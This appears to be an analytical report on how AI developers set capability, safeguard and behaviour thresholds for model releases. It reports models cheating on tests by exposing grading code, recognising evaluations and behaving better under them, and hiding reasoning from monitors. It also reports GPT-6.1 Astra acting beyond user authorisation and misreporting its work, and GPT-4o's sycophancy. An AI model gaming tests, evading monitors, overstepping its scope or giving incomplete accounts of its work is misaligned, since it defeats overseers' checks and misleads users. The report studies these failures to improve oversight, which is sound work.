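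They checked the forecasts against larger sets of requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low.

A tenfold error is small for an event this rare, but it could change a release decision. If the limit is one in 10,000, a forecast of one in 20,000 gives little reassurance, while a forecast of one in a million gives much more. Even then, the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes much less work than generating thousands of answers and judging each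 one.

Angell and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of answers needed to estimate a rare failure rate. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered version, and correct for the change. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's rate is one in 10,000. In their tests, 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of about that size, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly sampling the original model. It requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside testers usually don't. The researchers tried it on small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, so it still needs testing on the kind of model now being considered for release.

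*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. The method works in stages, each of which keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme answers and generates similar ones. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, behaviour that first appears after four stages has a probability of about one in 10,000. The researchers obtained estimates with as few as 200 prompts, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though only for wasteful behaviour such as extremely long answers. Because the prompts are artificial strings of text, the researchers present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use. A reviewer could use them to see whether a new model is worse than the last one, but not whether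 it meets the coding agent's limit of 1%.

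## Leaving a margin for tests that understate the model

The calculations in the previous section assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, and that testers can get it to do as much as anyone else will. If either assumption is wrong, extra runs only make testers more confident in a figure that is too low.

### Why results come out too low

Getting a model to do its best, which researchers call elicitation, takes work. Testers have to write good instructions, choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps), and let the model work for long enough. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes trying out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before running a model six times on each task in a larger set. Its staff then check whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. This usually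 takes at least one or two weeks. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days (METR, 2026).

Outsiders, including people who want to misuse a model, may put far more time and effort into drawing out its abilities than the company does. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason for conservative tests. Even good elicitation goes out of date, because a released model can become more capable without retraining as people build better scaffolds for it. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use.

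A third problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it saw one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. Because the study asked models directly, it doesn't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested without being asked, or how often it acts differently as a result.

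There is some evidence that newer models reason about being tested. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found substantial reasoning about the test environment in the model's written reasoning, but did not report how often this occurred. METR also warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

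Suppose the coding agent reaches outside its folder in 1.5% of risky sessions in real use, above the 1% limit. In testing, it recognises 60% of the sessions as tests and stays inside its folder in all of those. The measured rate is then about 0.6%, and the agent passes the 3,000-run test about 73% of the time. If it couldn't recognise the tests, it would almost never pass. With 30,000 runs and the same 95% confidence, the agent that recognises tests would pass almost every time. The developer could correct for this by lowering the limit on the measured rate to 0.4%, but only if it knew the 60% figure. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, makes tests harder to recognise.

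The last problem is saturation, when strong models pass nearly everything in a test. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A saturated test can't serve as a rule-out test, because no strong model gets a low score on it.

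### Alert levels

A developer can allow for these errors by acting when a model appears to reach an alert level, which is set below the dangerous level. The safety margin is the distance between the two levels.

Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. Their main purpose is to give warning if a model could reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, but reassesses a later version only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for release.

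In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company thought a revised version might reach the critical level within a few months, so it sped up its work on protections.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on added protections. If the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the test that triggered the alert was too easy. But the framework gives no numbers for the thresholds or the margin, so an outsider can't tell whether the company changed a threshold to correct it or to avoid being constrained by it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary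 on the April 2026 version, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

### Calculating an alert level

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous at a task horizon of 40 hours. A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert rather than the model. The developer tests its models every two months and expects the horizon to double every four months, which was the rate in METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also expects that better tools could multiply a model's horizon by 1.5.

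Between two tests, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.41. The alert level is the dangerous level divided by both factors:

40 / (1.41 × 1.5) ≈ 19 hours

On the same trend, a measured horizon of 19 hours would reach 40 hours in a little over four months. The margin therefore amounts to about two months for the gap between tests and a little over two for better tools.

The table shows how the alert level changes when the developer changes one assumption.

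| Assumption changed | Alert level |
|---|---|
| None | 19 hours |
| Tests are four months apart | 13 hours |
| The horizon doubles every three months | 17 hours |
| Better tools double the horizon | 14 hours |
| The true horizon may be twice the measured one | 9 hours |

The last row matters because these measurements are imprecise. METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

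The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move the 19-hour alert level by about an hour. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for that error would lower the alert level to about 8 hours.

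A wide margin causes more false no-gos. If measurements have METR's usual error and the developer uses the 9-hour alert level, a model with a true horizon of 10 hours, a quarter of the dangerous level, would set off the alert in more than half of tests.

The tests can also overstate a model. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and most jobs are less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Taken literally, that is a horizon of roughly three hours or less on those tasks. A developer should therefore set the dangerous level using tasks like those in its threat model before it adds a margin for understatement.

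### When the alert level is beyond the test

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A developer using those tasks couldn't reliably tell whether a model had reached the 19-hour alert level, let alone 40 hours.

METR had anticipated this. The tasks behind its first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and in February METR (2026) described even its enlarged set as nearly saturated. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the range. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

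Newsroom America reported that on 20 November METR updated its chart with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. The 16-hour warning applied to the older set, and longer tasks should raise the limit, but they won't make measurement easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of the update, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, so testers will probably have to estimate more of the human times.

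A developer could instead lower its alert level into the range the test can measure. But if that level were 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have set off the alert in February 2026.

### Deciding how to score cheating

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a result can also depend on a scoring rule. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

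METR calculated the task horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with the 19-hour alert level.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Above |

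A company that chose the rule after seeing these results could pick whichever rule led to the decision it wanted. Even the lowest estimate gives little reassurance, since its interval extends to the dangerous level of 40 hours.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success assumes the model could have done so. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

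The right rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats depends on the threat model. If the worry is that an agent will break out of its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, a successful exploit is evidence of that ability, and scoring it as zero hides the evidence. If the worry is that a model could do months of research without people, stealing the answer to an exercise is little evidence either way. The developer should write the rule into the trace record before testing begins, and report the rate of cheating separately whichever rule it chooses. It should also keep the wording of the tasks constant, because METR believes that wording can affect how often a model cheats.

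METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in what models can do. That may well be right, but METR reached this conclusion without a robust result from the test designed to measure the ability.

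### Treating a threshold as crossed

When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can assume that it has. OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin in its Frontier Governance Framework. It has applied this margin when it was "unable to rule out" that a model had reached a new threshold, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did much the same when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

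This policy gives the developer a reason to build harder tests, because if its tests are saturated, it can't rule out dangerous abilities and has to add safeguards. But those safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. Safeguards against biological misuse can block questions from students and laboratory staff, and safeguards against cyberattacks can get in the way of people who defend computer systems. If the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards hinder these users without improving safety.

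Reviewers also learn little from the policy once every new model triggers it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, from Sol, the flagship, to Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The safeguards may be worth having on all of them, but a result that everyone expected can't change anyone's estimate of a model's risk, and the developer has less reason to keep running the test. Reviewers then have to look at how well the safeguards work and whether the model has reached the next threshold, as OpenAI decided Astra had for cybersecurity.

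Assuming the worst has more serious consequences at the next threshold, "Critical", because a company that doesn't have safeguards ready during development may need to stop work. The company will therefore be under more pressure to conclude that it can rule the threshold out. OpenAI's wording allows it to do so, because it describes what the company has done in the past without promising to do it every time, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

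The developer can limit that room by deciding before testing what result would rule out a model having reached the threshold. For the 40-hour horizon, it could assemble tasks that take experts at least 40 hours and write down how many a model must fail, after serious elicitation, for reviewers to treat it as below the dangerous level.

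## Setting thresholds for safeguards once a capability threshold is crossed

A developer may treat a model as dangerous because tests showed that it could contribute to a harm or because tests failed to rule that out. In either case, reviewers have to decide whether the model's safeguards reduce the risk to a level the company accepts.

The developer can use its risk tolerance to calculate how much its safeguards must reduce risk. Suppose it estimates that releasing a model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by 2 percentage points, and it accepts a rise of 0.1 points. The safeguards together must remove 95% of the added risk. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests in a test could fall well short of that, because some requests may never reach the classifier and attackers can try again after a refusal. The developer therefore needs a separate threshold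 for each way the protection could fail.

### The parts of a safeguard threshold

The thresholds in the last column are invented.

| Part | Failure it guards against | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A harmful request arrives by a route where the safeguard isn't running | On every route to the model, the safeguard blocks and records a daily test request |
| Catch rate | The safeguard runs but lets a harmful request through | It blocks at least 95% of a hidden set of harmful requests |
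| Effort to defeat | A determined attacker finds a way round it | Skilled testers find no reusable bypass in 1,000 hours |
| Speed of response | The safeguard detects the problem after the damage is done | Harmful activity stops before the fastest known route to harm is complete |
| False alarms | Legitimate users lose work, then switch the safeguard off or move to a less protected model | It blocks at most 1% of harmless requests |

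A safeguard's coverage can mean the activity it monitors or the activity it can stop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes monitoring all external use of the model with tools for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies that the monitoring excludes one programming interface, on which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. It also reports that for some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. Reviewers should count those requests separately.

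A catch rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. On OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra's replies scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety without a classifier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse. The two tests used different requests and scoring rules, and an answer that SecureBio didn't count as a refusal may still have been fairly harmless. Astra would have met a 95% threshold on OpenAI's test and missed it on SecureBio's, so the developer has to name the test before seeing the results.

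A threshold based on attacker effort needs to specify how many attempts or how much computing time the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, allowed 15 attempts per scenario when it tested whether instructions hidden in material an agent reads could redirect it. The estimated success rate over those attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For misuse, OpenAI worries most about "universal jailbreaks", techniques that work on many forbidden requests without redesign. It thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make finding them require great effort. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. An outsider would probably need more, because OpenAI's searchers could read the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies.

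However, if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the effort of finding it. A threshold for attacker effort should therefore come with a limit on how long the developer takes to close a bypass after learning of it.

How fast a safeguard must respond depends on how long the harm takes. The coding agent can delete a file in less than a second, so a monitor that reviews its actions afterwards can't save the file. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took up to 12 hours to build a working attack on an operating system, so a monitor would have much more time. The developer also has to decide when to start measuring the response time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes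 of learning about it, so it would have met a two-hour limit counted from the first alert. But the flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

Safeguards that catch more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. Astra refused more of SecureBio's harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66.2%, but the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%.

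Harmful requests are also rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of ten million conversations are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. That is too many for people to review, so developers often add a second filter. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses in its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour. It cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true detections. In the example above, a 185-fold cut would leave about 540 false alarms, which is manageable. But if the second filter also discarded half of the true alarms, the system would catch fewer than 50 of the 100 harmful conversations, even though the classifier alone catches 95%.

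### OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, from definition to release

The decision to release GPT-6 Astra shows how far a company puts its thresholds into numbers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can build, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal.

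OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of strong test results and expert assessments, but the announcement gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI therefore restricted internal work because of the threshold before deciding that the model had crossed it.

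OpenAI made that decision on 1 September, based on benchmarks and expert-supervised tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because the model might have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

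In the supervised tests, experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, while the successes OpenAI describes in its supervised tests were against one browser and one operating system. On a strict reading, the published evidence doesn't quite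 establish the first condition. OpenAI judged the evidence sufficient and chose the more restrictive level, which seems right given how much harm a false go could do.

The designation required safeguards against two failures: a malicious user using Astra to develop attacks on hardened critical systems, and the model taking a harmful action that nobody authorised. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly" prevent the first and "rapidly" detect and contain the second, but it did not publish a pass criterion for either word.

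OpenAI's threat model for malicious use includes an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It also covers users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts across several sessions or accounts. Testing single requests would miss this, so OpenAI assesses risk over whole operations and campaigns.

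The published tests concentrate on jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but OpenAI chose the prompts because they were designed to defeat earlier models, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. Astra's figure is for the model alone, without the classifiers that back it up.

Four outside organisations tested the model and its safeguards together. They rated each jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it allowed, then by how much of the model's skill survived. This is a better proxy for harm than a refusal rate, since a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write a working attack is little use to a criminal. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the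 company added protections against them.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its cyber abilities restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that people could use it for defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not to create exploits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the most advanced features would go to a small group of testers. Axios also reported that OpenAI had warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

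| Step | What OpenAI published | What rested on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" Critical, 7 August | No scores | Whether early results were strong enough to act on |
| Critical designation, 1 September | Benchmark scores, hours taken to break into real software | Whether the results amounted to "many" hardened systems |
| Protection against misuse | 91.5% refusal rate, computing time spent on attacks, outside testers' findings | How much resistance was enough |
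| Protection against unauthorised actions | Results of alignment tests, exceptions to monitoring | How quickly the monitor must act, and how many misses are acceptable |
| Release, 3 September | A summary of the safeguards | Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership had a fuller internal report, parts of which the company didn't publish because they could help attackers. That report may contain pass marks, but readers of the public documents can't tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if the model had refused 85% of the jailbreak requests.

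Restricting access also protects against misuse. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked it to write an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Restricting access protects the public only if the vetting works and criminals can't take over approved accounts. Vetting therefore needs a threshold too, such as the share of fake applicants that reviewers turn away in a test. To help prevent takeovers, OpenAI requires individual members of the programme to turn on extra account security.

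### Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reported the details from the company's Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access without this safeguard and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired and vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

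The cause was a flag intended for internal use, which switched off the classifiers' blocking. It also switched off logging, so nothing reached the people who normally review suspicious conversations.

A threshold for classifier accuracy could not have revealed this, because accuracy tests measure only what a classifier does with the requests it receives. The classifiers could have scored 100% in every test during those eleven months. Even the average catch rate across all traffic might have looked acceptable. If contractors accounted for 1% of requests, harmful requests were spread evenly, and the classifiers caught 95% of harmful requests everywhere else, the overall catch rate would still have been 94%. The rate on the contractors' platforms was zero, and an attacker who knew about the gap would have used those platforms.

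Each route to the model therefore needs its own coverage threshold. A simple check is to send a harmless request that the classifier is built to block, then confirm that it was blocked and that a record reached the reviewers. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless test file the same way. But this check would have covered the contractor platforms only if Anthropic had listed them as routes, and Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report.

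After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

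That conclusion is plausible, but the random sample adds only limited support. None of the 30 transcripts sampled from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts was concerning, but at 95% confidence, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be. This matters because Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired for a red-teaming role, where requests for dangerous information would have looked like ordinary work. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right transcripts.

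Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the revised rating covers chemical and biological weapons that aren't novel. The change makes sense even though Anthropic found no misuse, because the earlier estimate had assumed that the classifiers were running. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about.

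### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Layers of protection can fail together, as the coding agent and its blocker did when both misread the same path. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests therefore miss 1% together only if they fail independently. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the first layer of safeguards misses 10% of the requests it should catch. Overall, 5% get through if the second layer misses half of those, and 10% if it misses all of them. Anthropic's blocking and logging failed together on the contractor platforms because the same flag controlled both.

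A weakness shared by every layer also limits how much extra layers can help. Suppose 2% of harmful requests concern something that no layer recognises as dangerous, each layer still misses 10% of harmful requests overall, and the layers fail independently on the other 98%. At least 2% of harmful requests will then get through, however many layers are added.

| Number of layers | Missed if all failures are independent | Missed with the shared weakness |
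|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

The third and fourth layers make almost no difference. The developer would do better to look for the 2%.

OpenAI tries to reduce this kind of overlap in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". This should help where both would otherwise learn the same mistakes from the same examples. It would not help if the policy defining dangerous requests omitted a type of request, because the model and the classifier could both apply the policy correctly and still let those requests through.

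Safeguards are harder to keep independent when the model itself is the threat. OpenAI's main protection against unauthorised actions is the model's alignment, and its second is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and watches its actions. If alignment failed and the model deliberately misbehaved, it might also hide its reasoning, which would make the monitor less reliable. OpenAI tested part of this by instructing Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that saw only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra didn't know about the monitor. It caught substantially fewer when Astra had been told that its reasoning was being monitored, even without any instruction to hide it. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every successful attack, although OpenAI notes that the actions in this test were unusually incriminating.

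Some safeguards that look like two layers miss more than either part would alone. OpenAI's misuse monitor first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, then passes those to a slower model that decides whether to block the response. The monitor blocks a harmful response only if both stages catch it. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful cases that reach it, the monitor catches 81% and misses 19%. A reviewer who multiplied the two miss rates would wrongly report that it misses 1%. The design does save computing time and reduce false alarms.

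As with the coding agent and its blocker, the safest threshold applies to the whole system and counts only the requests that get past every layer. OpenAI told its outside testers which stage blocked each request, and that feedback could also show how well a later layer catches what earlier ones miss. Ruling out a combined miss rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful requests with no misses. Testing three layers separately, each with a 10% miss rate, seems to support the same 0.1% figure after a few hundred requests per layer, but the calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently.

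## Setting thresholds for unwanted behaviour

A model can cause harm without an attacker, for example by flattering a user who needed to hear doubts or by deleting a file it wasn't asked to touch. Thresholds for this kind of failure limit what the model does in ordinary use, regardless of its maximum capability.

Thresholds for unwanted behaviour need a different kind of test from capability thresholds. To test for a capability, testers push the model as hard as they can, and a few successes may be enough to show that it has the ability. To test behaviour, they try to reproduce normal conditions and count how often the model fails, because almost any model misbehaves occasionally. A model that misbehaves too often usually needs more training, whereas one that crosses a capability threshold needs safeguards around it.

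A company can set the limit in three ways:

- An absolute rate, such as the coding agent's limit of 1% of risky sessions.
- A relative limit, under which a new version may be no worse than the previous one, or only slightly worse.
- A reviewer's veto, which lets someone who has used the model stop the release without a number.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no release threshold for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them regardless of merit. The new version also fuelled users' anger, urged them towards impulsive acts and reinforced their negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

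That was OpenAI's second account of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, attributed it to relying too much on short-term feedback. The second account explains more of the mechanism. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that determine which answers a model learns to favour. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

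The update then went through the normal reviews.

| Review | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Passed | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI treated their view as one signal among several |
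| A/B test, which gave the update to a small group of users | Users seemed to like it | It measured approval |

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly made it part of the hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had tests for hallucination and deception, which it used mainly to track progress.

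The A/B test was the least useful evidence on this point. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, in which a model's answers look preferable but are no better. A test that counts approval can therefore score a sycophantic model higher than an honest one.

The reviewers could have combined the evidence as in this example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the sound ones. If the testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is bad rises from 10% to 31%. If users like 90% of both bad and sound updates, a good A/B result doesn't change that chance. OpenAI instead let the users' approval outweigh the testers' unease, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

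The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so behaviour that seriously misled one user in 100,000 could have affected about 5,000 people in a week.

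OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

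Neither account gives a pass mark for sycophancy. One possible test is to ask the model each factual question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a wrong answer, and count how often it switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one. The wording has to stay the same across model versions, since AISI found in 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. The test would miss sycophancy where there is no correct answer to abandon, such as praise for a reckless plan to quit a job, so people would have to judge those replies.

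### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold back a model because of its behaviour. On 28 September 2026, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to act beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

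Each failure makes the other worse. If the coding agent deletes a file outside its folder and reports this, the user may be able to restore the file from a backup. If the agent leaves the deletion out of its report, the user may not find out until the backup has expired.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A threshold for staying in scope therefore needs to be paired with one for finishing permitted work. Otherwise a developer could meet the first threshold by training an agent that gives up whenever something goes wrong.

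OpenAI published little about how it applied its standard. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed limit. But Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two safety evaluations, which suggests a comparison. The press accounts don't name the evaluations, give the scores or identify who at OpenAI made the decision. An outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded a limit or was only worse than GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra had been far inside the limit, a slightly worse successor might still have been acceptable.

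The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, called OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra one of the clearest signs that misbehaving agents could slow the industry down. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

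OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the failures that stopped GPT-6.1. The new model may omit much less than GPT-6.1 did, but readers can't check without a published limit.

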